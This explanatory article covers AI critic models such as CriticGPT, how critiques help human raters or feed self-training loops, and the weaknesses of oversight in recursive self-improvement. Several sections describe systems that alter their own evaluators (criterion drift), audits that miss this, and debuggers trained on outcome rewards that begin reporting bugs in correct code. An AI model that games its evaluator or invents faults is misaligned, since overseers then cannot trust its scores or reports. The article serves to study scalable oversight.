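# AI critics and self-improvement: models that help people judge, and models that train on their own critiques

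## What a critic model is and where its critiques can go

A critic model is a language model that reads a question and an answer, then describes what is wrong with the answer. The answer usually comes from another language model, called the generator, but one model can do both jobs under different prompts. Developers mainly use critics either to help people judge AI output, by showing them faults they would have missed, or to produce judgments that are used in training without a person reading them.

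Pre-training teaches a language model to predict text, which gives it no particular tendency to produce the answer a user wants. OpenAI turned such a model into ChatGPT with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Paid raters compare several answers to the same question and score them, and a separate reward model learns to predict those scores. The developer then adjusts the generator's weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine what it writes) so that its answers score higher with the reward model. This last stage needs a reward model because it involves far more answers than people could read.

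McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) explain in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* that RLHF takes advantage of the fact that people can usually judge an answer faster and more easily than they can write a good one. But RLHF rewards whatever raters approve of, including mistakes they fail to notice. If two programs look equally tidy and one of them leaks files, a rater who misses the leak may well prefer the leaky one, and training will then make the generator more likely to write programs like it. Scalable oversight refers to methods that help people judge AI output correctly as it becomes too hard to judge unaided, and a critic is one of the simplest.

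An evaluator here is anything that decides whether one answer is better than another. It can be a person, a suite of software tests, a program that checks mathematical proofs, a reward model or a critic. A reward model gives only a number, so a person who doubts it has nothing to examine. A critic like the one McAleese and colleagues trained quotes a passage from the answer and comments on the fault in it, so a person can check the passage. Critics that also give a score or a verdict (accept or reject) are called verifiers. In actor-critic reinforcement learning, "critic" refers instead to a numerical estimate of future reward.

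### One critique, three routes

OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) introduces the critic model CriticGPT with a short coding example. The task is to write a Python function that opens the file at a given path but refuses any file outside the directory /safedir. ChatGPT's answer converts the path to its full form and then uses Python's startswith function to check whether it begins with "/safedir".

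The startswith check compares characters without regard to directory boundaries. A file at /safedir_backup/passwords.txt is outside the permitted directory, but the function opens it because the path begins with "/safedir". CriticGPT quoted the faulty line and wrote that a user could bypass the check with a similarly named directory or a symlink (a file-system entry that points somewhere else). It suggested using commonpath, a Python function that compares whole directory names, or a more robust method.

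That comment can now go to a rater, back to the generator, or into a training set.

**A critique can go to a rater.** A person scoring ChatGPT's answer sees the comment next to the code. She may never have thought of the backup directory herself, but after reading the comment she can try such a path, see the function open the file, and lower the score. The reward model learns from her rating along with many others, and the generator trained against it becomes somewhat less likely to guard a directory with a prefix check. The critique affects the generator's weights only through her judgment, and she can reject it.

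A critique can go back to the model that wrote the answer, which then uses it to rewrite the function. This user gets better code, but the model's weights don't change, so the next user who asks the same question may get `startswith` again. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) calls this "inference refinement" and distinguishes it from "model optimization", which changes the model's parameters. The revision is also only as good as the comment. A model that just follows the suggestion to use `commonpath` will block `/safedir_backup`, but a symlink inside `/safedir` can still lead outside it unless the program first works out where the link points.

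A critique can go **into a training set**. A program turns it into a label, such as "this answer is bad" or "the revised answer is better than the original", and the developer trains the generator on thousands of these labels without anyone reading them. In self-rewarding models, the same model writes the answers and judges them. The generator retains what it learns, as it does when trained on human ratings, but the labels cost much less to collect because no rater has to spend time on them.

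McAleese and colleagues make a related distinction between two research traditions, which can use identical critiques for different purposes. Work on self-correction devotes extra computation to critiques to improve the model's final answer, whereas scalable oversight tries to improve the judgment of the person assessing the answer.

A critique can also be false. Suppose ChatGPT had instead written a correct version of the function, which follows every symlink to its real destination and then compares whole directory names. The critic objects that a user could get out of the directory with a path such as /safedir/../etc/passwd, where the two dots mean "go up one level". The objection sounds expert but is wrong, because resolving the path removes the dots before the comparison.

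A careful rater runs the function on that path, sees that it rejects the path, and deletes the comment. A rater who is in a hurry or doesn't know Python's path functions well believes the comment and marks down correct code. OpenAI lists this among CriticGPT's limitations, saying that trainers sometimes make labelling mistakes after seeing a problem the model has invented. One wrong rating among many thousands probably does little harm. McAleese and colleagues worry about consistent errors, because a critic can remove some human biases but introduce new ones. If raters keep accepting the same false objection, their errors no longer cancel out, and RLHF may get worse.

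When the false comment goes back to the generator, the model rewrites a correct function. It may only add a redundant check, or it may break the comparison. Either way, the damage is limited to that one answer and the user who runs it.

In the training set, the same comment labels good code as bad, and the generator's weights shift away from writing code like it. Nothing in the procedure distinguishes this label from a correct one. If the generator and the critic are the same model, the next round of critiques will probably repeat the mistake, because the model that made it is still grading the answers. People might later notice that the model has become worse at file handling, but they would see only a drop in an aggregate score, and the comment that helped cause it would be hard to find among thousands of others.

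An automatic test that tries the dotted path would have exposed the false objection just as well as the careful rater did. Such a test is an outside signal, meaning information that the model did not produce itself. Human judgments and reference solutions are also outside signals. A developer can take people out of the process and still keep an outside signal in it, and it matters a good deal whether they do.

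### In the loop, on the loop, closed

Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 and sorted the field along two axes. One axis is what the system improves: its behaviour in use (393 papers), its weights through training (340), its evaluator (318), or the process of AI research itself (139). The remaining 60 papers concern theory, limits and safety. The other axis is who validates the improvement, and it has three levels:

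- *Human in the loop*: a person reviews each change before it takes effect.
- *Human on the loop*: the signal that drives improvement comes from an automatic source, such as a test suite or a reward model, while people audit the results and decide whether to deploy.
- *Closed loop*: the system generates, validates and applies its own improvements with no human review.

The three routes only partly match these levels. RLHF with a critic is partly human-in-the-loop, because a rater reads each critique, and partly human-on-the-loop, because the reward model trained on her ratings then scores many answers that no one sees. Chen, Wang and Qu list reward models among the automatic signals typical of human-on-the-loop systems. Revision using only the model's own critique is a closed loop, but its effects end with the conversation. Training on unread critiques is human-on-the-loop if people examine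 the new model before release, and closed if the model goes into service or starts the next round without that check.

*CARE* (2026) describes a customer-service system that works at the middle level. It automatically reviews its agents' past conversations, traces errors to their causes and trains the agents. A newly trained version reaches customers only if it passes an evaluation and a deployment gate. People do not approve individual lessons, but they still control which versions are released.

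According to Chen, Wang and Qu, "nearly all" the papers they surveyed belong at this middle level, and the closed-loop row of their grid is sparse throughout. This is a rough observation, because they give no count for each level and sorted the papers largely by keyword rules applied to titles and abstracts, with one person making corrections. They can also see the big AI companies' work only where the companies publish it, so the most automated systems may be missing from the sample.

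It is also unclear how much the auditing achieves. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, read the full text of 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursive self-improvement. Only 54 tested the final system on tasks that had not been used to select it, and 9 reported no evaluation beyond the tasks used during development. The true share with a separate test may be even lower. An AI assistant proposed most of the codes, and in a random sample that a human coded independently, the share with a properly separate test fell from 60% to 45%. Someone who looks only at scores the loop has already optimised is formally on the loop, but would have little chance of spotting the effects of a false critique.

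*Closed* has a second sense, which concerns the source of the evidence rather than whether people are involved. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) calls a loop epistemically closed to the extent that its training targets, evaluators and evidence all come from the same family of models, with no independent signal of correctness. By this standard, a loop in which a model trains on its own critiques is closed, or very nearly, even if a person glances at the scores once a month, while unattended training against a proof checker is not closed, because the checker provides an independent signal.

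### Recursive self-improvement and the choice of evaluator

The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a sufficiently intelligent machine could design better machines, since designing machines is itself an intellectual task. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes the repetition this implies, in which one AI system creates a second, which creates a third, and so on. This is usually called recursive self-improvement, whether a system modifies itself or builds a new one. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), the process can run through a whole research organisation of people, AI agents and automated evaluators, provided that the improvements from one cycle add to the capacity for further improvement. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, describe the large-scale version, in which AI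 systems enlarge the effective research workforce, which then produces better AI systems.

The proviso about capacity excludes many kinds of self-improvement. A generator that trains on critiques and learns to write safer file-handling code is improving itself, and may continue to do so for several rounds. The process becomes recursive if the training also makes the model better at producing the next improvement, for instance by making it a sharper critic. Chen, Zhu and Zheng call whatever procedure proposes the changes the *improver*, and they point out that a loop can produce steady, repeatable gains even if its improver never changes. Whether a recursive process would also accelerate is a separate question.

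There remains the matter of what "better" means from one round to the next, and for Chen, Wang and Qu this is the central division in the field. What they call bounded self-refinement improves a system against a fixed, external evaluator. Open-ended recursive self-improvement changes the system and also the criteria by which it counts as improved, with no fixed anchor outside. (This makes their use of "recursive" narrower than the general definition, which is silent about the evaluator.)

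In the file-access task, a fixed evaluator might be a set of twenty paths, some permitted and some forbidden, that every version of the generator's function must handle correctly. If version one gets twelve right and version five gets eighteen, the function has improved at handling those paths. If the evaluator is instead a critic that trains alongside the generator, it might stop objecting to prefix checks by round five. The generator's scores would then rise even though it still writes `startswith`. Chen, Zhu and Zheng call this criterion drift. Once the judge changes between rounds, scores from different rounds are no longer on the same scale, and they can rise because of that change alone.

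Of the 90 studies reviewed, 14 let the system alter its own evaluator, rubric or tests, so the practice is uncommon even among researchers who have chosen the most ambitious label for their work. Eight of those 14 reported no fixed external reference as a safeguard on the changes.

There is still an argument for changing the evaluator. A generator that passes all twenty paths has nothing more to learn from them, and it may have learned to pass those twenty in particular. The Red Queen Gödel Machine lets agents and evaluators develop together, on the reasoning that a criterion that suits a weak agent may not stay valid as the agent improves. It also tests each replacement grader against fixed objective or human labels before the grader takes over. Chen, Zhu and Zheng regard this as a partial remedy because it makes the graders comparable with one another, but not the scores that successive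 graders give.

Critic-assisted rating has a milder form of the same difficulty. The evaluator is a person using a critic, so part of the evaluator changes whenever the developer retrains the critic. Raters who used to accept the prefix check start to catch it, and average scores may fall even though the generator is no worse.

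## How a critic is trained to help human raters

The closest predecessor to CriticGPT criticised summaries instead of code. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) had paid labellers write questions that called for a summary of one aspect of a story, Wikipedia article or news report. A language model answered the questions, labellers wrote down what was wrong with its answers, and the researchers fine-tuned a model to reproduce those critiques. One question was about the setting of a story in which a quiet king does all the work himself. The answer was that the story is set in a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that the answer should have mentioned that the setting is a video game.

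Saunders and colleagues trained a single model to write answers, judge whether an answer had a flaw, write critiques, and judge whether a critique was helpful. They trained these tasks together so that the critic would have any information the generator had about mistakes. However, the model could recognise some flawed answers without being able to state the flaw.

To test whether the critiques helped labellers, the researchers gave them a question and a summary and asked for as many different criticisms as they could think of. Half of the labellers worked alone. The others also saw eight critiques from the model (fewer if some were duplicates), sorted by the model's own estimate of how helpful each one was. They could adopt a critique with a click and then edit it. The summaries came from the model, from a person doing the task honestly, or from the same person trying to hide a flaw in the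 text. Each kind of summary was tested with and without help, and six labellers took each question, one for each of the six conditions.

Labellers who were shown critiques written by a model found about 50% more faults. On summaries by the model, unaided labellers found something to criticise 54% of the time and gave an average rating of 5.6 out of 7. With help, they criticised 78% of the summaries and the average rating fell to 4.9. But most of the assisted group's criticisms came from the model, and labellers edited only 15.3% of the ones they adopted, so they might have been accepting anything that sounded plausible.

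The deliberately misleading summaries allow a check on this, because the person who hid each flaw could say whether another labeller had found it. Assisted labellers found the flaw 45% of the time and unaided labellers 27%. Each figure has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. The gap is roughly two and a half times its own standard error, so the effect is probably real, though its size is uncertain.

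The writers of the misleading summaries also judged whether the other criticisms were valid. They accepted 71% of those from assisted labellers and 73% of those from unaided ones, so help did not make labellers noticeably less discriminating. With assistance, valid criticisms rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary, and invalid ones, calculated from these acceptance rates, rose from about 0.23 to 0.39.

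The increase was largest for minor faults, especially omissions, and smaller for serious ones. The task was also fairly easy. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) says that a person needs only about ten minutes to evaluate such a summary, and the labellers were told to read no more of the passage than they needed. The critiques may therefore have helped partly by pointing to text the labellers had skipped. Still, the model's critiques were on average clearly less helpful than people's, so a critic can help a rater without being better than the rater.

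### Planting bugs to make critiques gradable

McAleese and colleagues trained CriticGPT to critique programming answers from ChatGPT's training pipeline, and they replaced imitation with RLHF. A critic trained by imitation learns to write what a labeller would have written, while one trained with RLHF learns to write critiques that people rate highly, which can include some that no labeller would have thought of.

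This only works if people can rate critiques well. To grade a critique of a program, a person has to know what is wrong with the program, which is what raters had trouble finding. McAleese and colleagues got around this problem by paying contractors to add bugs to the programs deliberately.

A contractor inserts a subtle bug into an answer by ChatGPT, then describes the bug as if she had caught it while reviewing someone else's code. In one example, ChatGPT wrote a function that makes a list of n empty lists using the Python expression `[[] for _ in range(n)]`. The contractor changes this to `[[]] * n`. The new version is shorter and prints the same result, but Python now creates a single inner list and refers to it n times, so an item added to the first list also appears in all the others.

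Contractors could test each bug on an existing critic, and OpenAI told them to keep bugs that the critic missed in at least one of three attempts. OpenAI didn't enforce this rule strictly, but the bugs still became noticeably subtler. It also updated the critic twice during the collection, so for many of the later bugs, the critic was an early version of CriticGPT.

The same contractor then reads four critiques of the broken program, three by models and one based on her own description of the bug. She scores each from 1 to 7 on several questions:

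- Did it point out the planted bug?
- Did it miss any other clear and severe problem?
- Does it contain a nitpick (a trivial complaint)?
- Does it contain a fake problem?
- How concise is it?
- How good is it overall, compared with the others?

She planted the bug, so she can answer the first question without analysing the program again. A critique of the function's name that doesn't mention the shared list has missed the bug, even if it is well written.

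A rater comparing critiques of ordinary code has no description of a known bug to check them against. She might prefer a critique for its style, be unable to check an obscure claim, or fail to notice a serious fault that all the critiques missed. Many answers have no serious fault, so comparing critiques of them teaches the critic little. McAleese and colleagues found that contractors agreed with one another most often on whether a critique mentioned a known bug. When they compared critiques of ordinary low-rated answers with no reference description, they often disagreed about which was better.

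Disagreement of this kind makes the ratings noisy, and a reward model that learns from noisy ratings gives the critic poor guidance. Critics trained only on unmodified code did much worse at finding both planted and natural bugs. (GPT-4 did the grading in this comparison, not people.)

A drawback of planting bugs is that contractors don't make the same mistakes as language models. Planted bugs were more severe on average and harder for people to find than the natural ones in the tests. CriticGPT also learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the planted bugs. McAleese and colleagues suggest training models to plant the bugs, which might produce mistakes closer to the ones models make.

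The remaining steps are ordinary RLHF. A reward model learns to predict the contractors' overall rankings of critiques, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) then adjusts the critic's weights to raise the scores the reward model gives it. PPO limits how far each update can move the critic, which makes training more stable.

The critic started from the same saved weights as ChatGPT and received less fine-tuning, but it missed planted bugs substantially less often. McAleese and colleagues estimate that ChatGPT would have needed about 30 times as much pre-training computation to match it. They call this estimate a naive extrapolation, and it applies only to planted bugs.

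### Choosing among 28 critiques

Reinforcement learning also made the critic cautious. On natural bugs, without further processing, it made fewer false claims than ChatGPT prompted to act as a critic, but its critiques could be less thorough. McAleese and colleagues therefore added a search, called Force Sampling Beam Search, that runs whenever someone uses the critic.

Every quotation in a critique opens with the same mark, and the search program can insert that mark itself. The critic then has to quote a passage and say something about it, even if it would otherwise have stopped writing. The program collects 4 × (2 × 3 + 1) = 28 critiques of each answer, or four batches of seven, and keeps the one with the highest value of

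`rm_score + LENGTH_MODIFIER × num_highlights`

Here `rm_score` is the reward model's score for the critique and `num_highlights` is the number of passages it quotes. The developer chooses `LENGTH_MODIFIER`, the bonus for each quoted passage.

Suppose one critique quotes two passages and has a reward-model score of 1.0, while another quotes five and scores 0.4. With a bonus of 0.1 per passage, the shorter critique wins 1.2 to 0.9. With a bonus of 0.3, the longer one wins 1.9 to 1.6. The developer can therefore get longer or shorter critiques by changing the bonus, without retraining the critic.

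McAleese and colleagues tried four settings, matched to the 10th, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of the critique lengths the search produced. In their results, "CriticGPT" normally means the critic at the 50th-percentile setting, which quotes four passages on average. When they ran the search with ordinary ChatGPT, its critiques became more thorough but still contained many false claims, so the search doesn't replace the training.

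### How well CriticGPT did

Contractors from the pool that rates ChatGPT's answers also wrote critiques, as a human comparison. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python. They could run the code and consult manuals, and they took a median of about 50 minutes per answer. Other contractors then compared critiques without knowing who or what had written them.

Human raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques of planted bugs to human ones more than 80% of the time. Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT also caught many more of the bugs than the contractors did. McAleese and colleagues attribute this mainly to the contractors' shorter reviews, then to gaps in their knowledge of particular Python libraries, and lastly to the difficulty of the bugs. They also say some people could surely beat the models, so the result applies to the contractors OpenAI employed and is little evidence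 about the best programmers.

Planted bugs are also what CriticGPT trained on, which makes the result on natural bugs more informative. There, contractors preferred its critiques to human ones in 63% of cases, counting a tie as half a win. (OpenAI's announcement also gives a figure of 63%, but for CriticGPT against ChatGPT. The two results happen to be almost identical.)

The natural bugs in this test came from answers that a rater had already marked down for a clear fault. The test therefore doesn't measure how well the critic finds natural bugs that people miss, which are the ones raters most need help with.

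In another experiment, McAleese and colleagues ran the critic on many answers from ChatGPT's training data that one rater had called "flawless". Most of these answers were not about code. When the critic reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor agreed that the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate test without critiques, a second rater gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers.

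The critic clearly led people to faults in data that had passed as perfect. But the 24% covers only answers the critic had flagged, while the 6% comes from "flawless" answers rated without that filter. Suppose that 60 of 1,000 such answers are bad enough for an unaided second rater to notice, and that the critic flags 250 answers, including all 60. Then 24% of the flagged answers are bad even if the critiques don't help raters notice anything more. The experiment doesn't separate the critic's skill at choosing answers to recheck from its skill at explaining what is wrong with them. Both are useful, but a developer who only wanted the first could have the critic choose the answers and hide its comments from the raters.

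McAleese and colleagues also tested people working with the critic. Each contractor started with CriticGPT's critique and could keep, edit or delete its comments and add new ones. Contractors often kept comments unchanged or deleted them, but added their own less often.

These teams wrote substantially more thorough critiques than contractors working alone, but no more thorough than CriticGPT's own, which fits with how seldom contractors added anything. Having a person on the team reduced the number of false or trivial claims compared with CriticGPT alone, though the teams still made more of them than contractors alone.

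Other contractors preferred the team's critiques to human ones 60% of the time, and they preferred critiques by CriticGPT alone to human ones 63% of the time. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so there is no sign that raters valued the team's critiques more than CriticGPT's overall, even though the team's were more accurate.

In one experiment, critiques from an early version of the critic, without the search, did not significantly help contractors judge solutions to difficult competition problems. The contractors saw two solutions to a problem, one that passed the tests and one that failed, and had 20 minutes to say which was correct without running the code. McAleese and colleagues had to sample ChatGPT many times to find correct solutions to problems this hard, but they sampled only one critique per solution. They suspect that this imbalance explains the failure, which is plausible, but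 they did not test whether more computation for the critic would have helped.

The competition result matters because it measures whether people reached the right verdict, whereas the preference results measure whether other people, who were shown a description of the known bug, liked the critiques. A critic could score well on preference and still give little help to someone deciding between two convincing programs.

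### Finding more faults means inventing more

CriticGPT correctly explained how to get past the startswith check. But in the same critique, it criticized the code for opening the file in read mode because this ignored people who might want to write to it, although the task never mentioned writing. It ended by saying that all the issues had to be addressed. McAleese and colleagues use this critique to show that the model can find a real vulnerability while overstating the seriousness of everything else.

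Throughout the project, critiques that made more claims were more likely to mention a particular bug, but also more likely to include something false or trivial. Models that invented more faults also tended to catch more real ones.

The two sides of this trade-off are usually called precision, the share of a critic's claims that are true, and recall, the share of real faults that it finds. In a hypothetical set of 100 programs with one bug each, a critic that makes one comment per program and finds 50 of the bugs has 50% precision and 50% recall. A second critic that makes four comments per program and finds 80 of the bugs has 80% recall, but its precision is only 20%, because 320 of its 400 comments are false. A rater who uses the second critic has to recognise and reject those 320 comments.

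Changing the length bonus moves CriticGPT between these two kinds of behaviour. Training can improve precision and recall together. On natural bugs, CriticGPT scored higher on both than a version of ChatGPT trained with a similar amount of data and computation. A human partner also improves the trade-off, because a person can delete a false comment and keep the true one next to it, while the length bonus can only favour critiques with more or fewer comments. This selective editing is probably why the teams made fewer false claims than CriticGPT alone did at the same level of thoroughness, under any of its settings.

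Nobody knows which setting is best for RLHF. To find out, a developer would have to collect a full set of ratings at each setting and train a generator on each set, which McAleese and colleagues considered too expensive. The best setting also depends on who reads the critiques. A paid rater can spend most of an hour checking doubtful comments, but a programmer at work will start ignoring a tool that is often wrong. OpenAI therefore accepted somewhat lower recall in its later code reviewer, according to *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025).

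McAleese and colleagues list several limits of their work. The critic invented faults less often than ChatGPT did, but the rate was still "quite high" in absolute terms. The programs were short, and the critic could not work with multiple files or look around a codebase. They also did not study bugs spread across many lines, where no single passage is wrong by itself. Quoting a passage and commenting on it may be a poor way to explain such bugs.

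### Critics in 2025 and 2026

Review systems have since moved beyond short snippets. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on 1,000 proposed changes to open-source projects, each known to have contained a bug. Human reviewers had caught some of the bugs, which were fixed before the project accepted the change. Others were discovered later, and the researchers traced them back to the change that introduced them. The agent could search the whole codebase and run code, but nobody told it that there was a bug. It succeeded if at least two of three AI judges decided that one of its five most serious findings matched the known bug.

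The best agent, which used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, found 71.9% of the bugs, compared with 47.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 about five months earlier. These are general-purpose models instructed to review code, and the gain came from newer models, not from a new way of training critics.

Claude Opus 5 found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught and 64.2% of those found only after the project had accepted the change. The CriticGPT results lacked a figure like the second, which covers bugs that had got past any human review the change received. On 800 further tasks from a large company's private code, which the models can't have seen in training, performance fell by as much as 25.5%. Yang, He and their co-authors attribute part of the fall to bugs that a reviewer can't recognise from the changed lines alone. Bugs that required reasoning across distant parts of a program, a difficulty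 McAleese and colleagues did not examine, were also harder to find in general.

However, the test measures only recall. Every task contains a known bug, and an agent that finds it scores the same even if its other four findings are invented. The jump from 47.7% to 71.9% therefore doesn't show whether newer critics make fewer false claims. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) reports a false-positive rate with each recall figure, so readers can see whether critics that find more bugs also make more false claims.

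Comparing critics with human reviewers gives some evidence about false claims. In *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026), ChatGPT reviewed 179 code changes that people had already reviewed. It repeated only 10% of the human reviewers' suggestions. It also raised many other issues, about 40% of which were meaningful. A critic that notices different things from a person is useful as an assistant, but here the person would have had to discard more than half of the issues it added.

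*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) reports that developers adopted 16.6% of code suggestions from AI agents and 56.5% of those from human reviewers. The gap suggests that developers found the AI agents' suggestions less useful overall. It doesn't measure accuracy, because a developer may decline a correct suggestion that isn't worth the effort, or accept a colleague's suggestion out of politeness.

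Training can teach a model to invent faults. In *PreciseCoder*, Zhan, Chai and colleagues (2026) studied models trained to debug programs with a reward given only when the final program passes its tests. The models fixed more programs, but they also made more edits and began to report bugs in correct code. A reward based only on the final result gives the model no reason to leave correct lines alone, provided its edits do no harm. When trained with a reward designed to make edits more precise, their model resolved more issues with smaller changes.

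In mathematics, critics have often approved solutions too readily. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) observed in *DeepCritic* that ordinary models asked to check a solution often repeated its reasoning and accepted it. They trained a small critic on about 4,500 long critiques in which a larger model checked each step, then checked its own verdict or tried another method. After they trained it further with reinforcement learning, it beat GPT-4o and other models at finding the first wrong step in a solution.

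Longer critiques are not always right, however, and the main example in *DeepCritic* contains an error. The problem asks for four consecutive positive even integers whose sum is a perfect square, so 4x + 12 = y², where x is the smallest of the four. The solution includes the claim that y − 2 and y + 2 must both be divisible by 4. After a long argument, the critic rejects this claim and concludes that y only has to be even. This overlooks the requirement that x also be even. If y = 2k, then x = k² − 3, which is even only when k is odd, and in that case y − 2 and y + 2 are both divisible by 4. The solution justifies its claim poorly, so marking the step down is defensible, but the claim is true, and a rater would have to redo the algebra to notice that the critic's correction is wrong.

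It is less clear that better critics lead people to better judgments. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), 29 professional developers reviewed programs, either starting from an AI-written review or working without one. Those given a review found a larger number of minor issues but not of serious ones. They mostly looked at the places the review pointed to and searched less elsewhere. If a critic misses the worst bug in a program, its comments may draw attention away from it. Saunders and colleagues also saw the largest gains in minor faults, but their labellers found more of the serious ones too. The difference may lie in the material, since a professional reading code can miss more by following a critic's comments than a labeller who has skimmed a passage.

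Critics can also advise the reviewer instead of judging the work. *Beyond Human-Likeness* (2026) cites a field experiment at ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference, in which AI feedback made human reviewers' comments more specific and easier to act on. This doesn't necessarily mean that the reviewers judged the papers more accurately.

How a critic presents its findings affects whether people can tell the good ones from the bad. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, gave people an AI assistant for checking factual claims, and their accuracy improved. People relied on the assistant too much when it showed its verdict, confidence and an explanation, but trusted it more appropriately when it showed only search results and evidence. CriticGPT's comments are closer to a verdict with an explanation, since each one asserts that something is wrong and explains why.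 But each comment is also attached to a line of code, so a rater who can run that line can get her own evidence.

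## How critic-assisted ratings improve the model

CriticGPT and the ChatGPT answers it criticises both come from GPT-4 models. OpenAI concluded that using RLHF on GPT-4 could help people produce better RLHF data for GPT-4. This is a limited kind of self-improvement, because one version of the model contributes to another's training only through the raters' judgments.

A comment such as the one about the prefix check affects users only after a person has rated the output and the developer has trained the reward model, trained the generator, and decided to release the new version.

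A false comment is easiest to stop at the first stage, where the rater can delete it. If the rater misses it, a second reviewer might catch the mistake before the reward model learns from it, but such checks cover only part of the data. When OpenAI collected comparisons of critiques to train CriticGPT, more experienced reviewers rechecked a median of 14% of each contractor's tasks. In the third stage, nobody reads individual scores. In the fourth, people can hold back a bad model, but they judge the combined effect of all the ratings.

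The developer could then build the next critic from the improved generator, but that critic might not keep up with the answers it has to judge. Saunders and colleagues found that larger models wrote better critiques but also gave answers that were harder to criticise.

### People and computation

Critic-assisted rating is a form of scalable oversight, not self-correction. The generator improves only later, if the critic makes the raters' judgments better and the developer trains the generator on them. McAleese and colleagues note that self-correction has worked more clearly when the model receives new information along the way than when it has only its own critique.

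The closer rival to critic-assisted rating is training on critiques that nobody reads. In its purest form, a closed loop with no tests or reference answers, it differs as follows:

| | Critic-assisted rating | Closed loop |
|---|---|---|
| Who judges | A person who has read the critique | The model or a copy of it |
| Outside signal | What the rater knows, and what she learns by running the code | None |
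| What sets the pace | Raters' working hours | Available computation |
| Effect of a false critique | Distorts the rating if the rater believes it | Becomes a training label |

People are valuable as an outside signal partly because they make different mistakes from the model. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected judgments from 416 raters on 3,957 questions, such as whether an AI agent's plan was dangerous. They measured how much two judges' errors overlapped across the questions, with 0 for no relationship and 1 for complete overlap. The score was 0.41 for unassisted people and an AI model, and 0.60 for two models from different companies, Claude Sonnet and Gemini. Two copies of the same model would presumably score higher.

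Critic-assisted ratings are slow to collect. OpenAI's contractors typically spent about 50 minutes on a review. At that rate, reviewing 10,000 answers would take over 8,300 hours, or about two weeks for 100 people. Raters who only give a score would need less time, and a reward model trained on their ratings can score many more answers. But Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, point out that developers usually collect human labels in advance, so the labels can become less suited to the generator as training changes it. A closed loop can produce new labels for each version of the generator.

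### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a developer has 1,000 answers to rate, of which 300 contain a serious flaw and 700 are good. An evaluator can go wrong by missing a flaw or by faulting a good answer.

| Evaluator | Flaws missed | Good answers faulted | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater alone | 180 | 14 | 194 |
| Critic alone | 90 | 140 | 230 |
| Rater with critic | 105 | 35 | 140 |

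The critic finds 210 of the flaws, and the unaided rater finds only 120. But the critic also wrongly criticizes one good answer in five, so it makes the most errors overall. When the two work together, the rater rejects most of the critic's false criticisms and a few of its correct ones. The pair finds 195 flaws, nearly as many as the critic alone, with a quarter as many false criticisms.

The totals weight both errors equally, which may be wrong. Elasky and colleagues argue that accepting a wrong answer teaches the generator that flawed reasoning is fine, while rejecting a good answer only withholds a reward. That understates the harm of rejection in some cases. When training compares answers, it also pushes the generator away from what made the rejected answer good. Still, accepting a wrong answer could well do more harm than rejecting a good one.

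If a missed flaw does *w* times as much harm as a false complaint, the total harm is 180*w* + 14 for the rater alone, 90*w* + 140 for the critic alone, and 105*w* + 35 for the pair. The pair does the least harm when *w* is between about 0.3 and 7. Above 7, the developer would do better to leave the rater out, because her mistaken rejections of true comments would do more harm than the false complaints she removes.

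Critic-assisted ratings improve the model only if the rater can tell true comments from false ones. A rater who accepted every comment would just reproduce the critic's ratings more slowly. Elasky and colleagues observed something similar with language models as judges. In their study, a weaker model labelled a stronger model's answers to programming and logic problems after reading either the stronger model's defence of its answer alone or both the defence and a critique.

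The critic helped in three of the five pairings of a critic model with a judge model. In those three, the judge accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected right ones about as often as before. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The judges in those pairings also checked the answer much less once they had the critic's opinion, and tended to summarise that opinion instead of testing it. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, but the pattern is worth checking in human raters.

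### Why consistent errors do more damage

The pair in the example missed 105 flaws, but the effect on training depends on which ones it missed. Suppose the 300 flaws fall into 20 kinds with 15 examples each, and prefix checks are one kind.

If the misses are scattered, raters overlook about five of the 15 examples of each kind of flaw. Every kind still gets lower scores on average than good code does, so the reward model can learn to penalise all 20. If the pair instead always catches 13 kinds and always misses the other seven, it still misses 105 flaws (7 × 15), but its ratings don't train the reward model to score those seven kinds below good code.

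Collecting more ratings helps with scattered errors, which average out, but not with consistent ones. When raters consistently give prefix checks full marks, collecting ten times as many ratings would only give the reward model ten times as many examples of that error.

Reinforcement learning then makes the problem worse, because the generator tries many answers and moves towards those that score well. It will tend to pick up any flaw that raters don't penalize and that makes an answer shorter, easier to write or more impressive. In the next batch, the seven kinds may account for much more than 105 answers. False complaints can also mislead the generator. If raters wrongly fault 35 unrelated good answers, it learns little from these errors, but if all 35 use the same sound method, it may learn to avoid that method.

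A critic can make human errors more consistent, since thousands of raters may read comments from the same model. Shi and colleagues found a similar pattern with other kinds of AI help. On questions that Claude Sonnet got wrong, panels of three raters were right 36.7% of the time without help, but only 20.6% of the time when they saw three candidate answers from Sonnet, with reasons. Overall accuracy hardly changed, from 62.5% to 61.7%, because the panels with help did better on questions that Sonnet got right.

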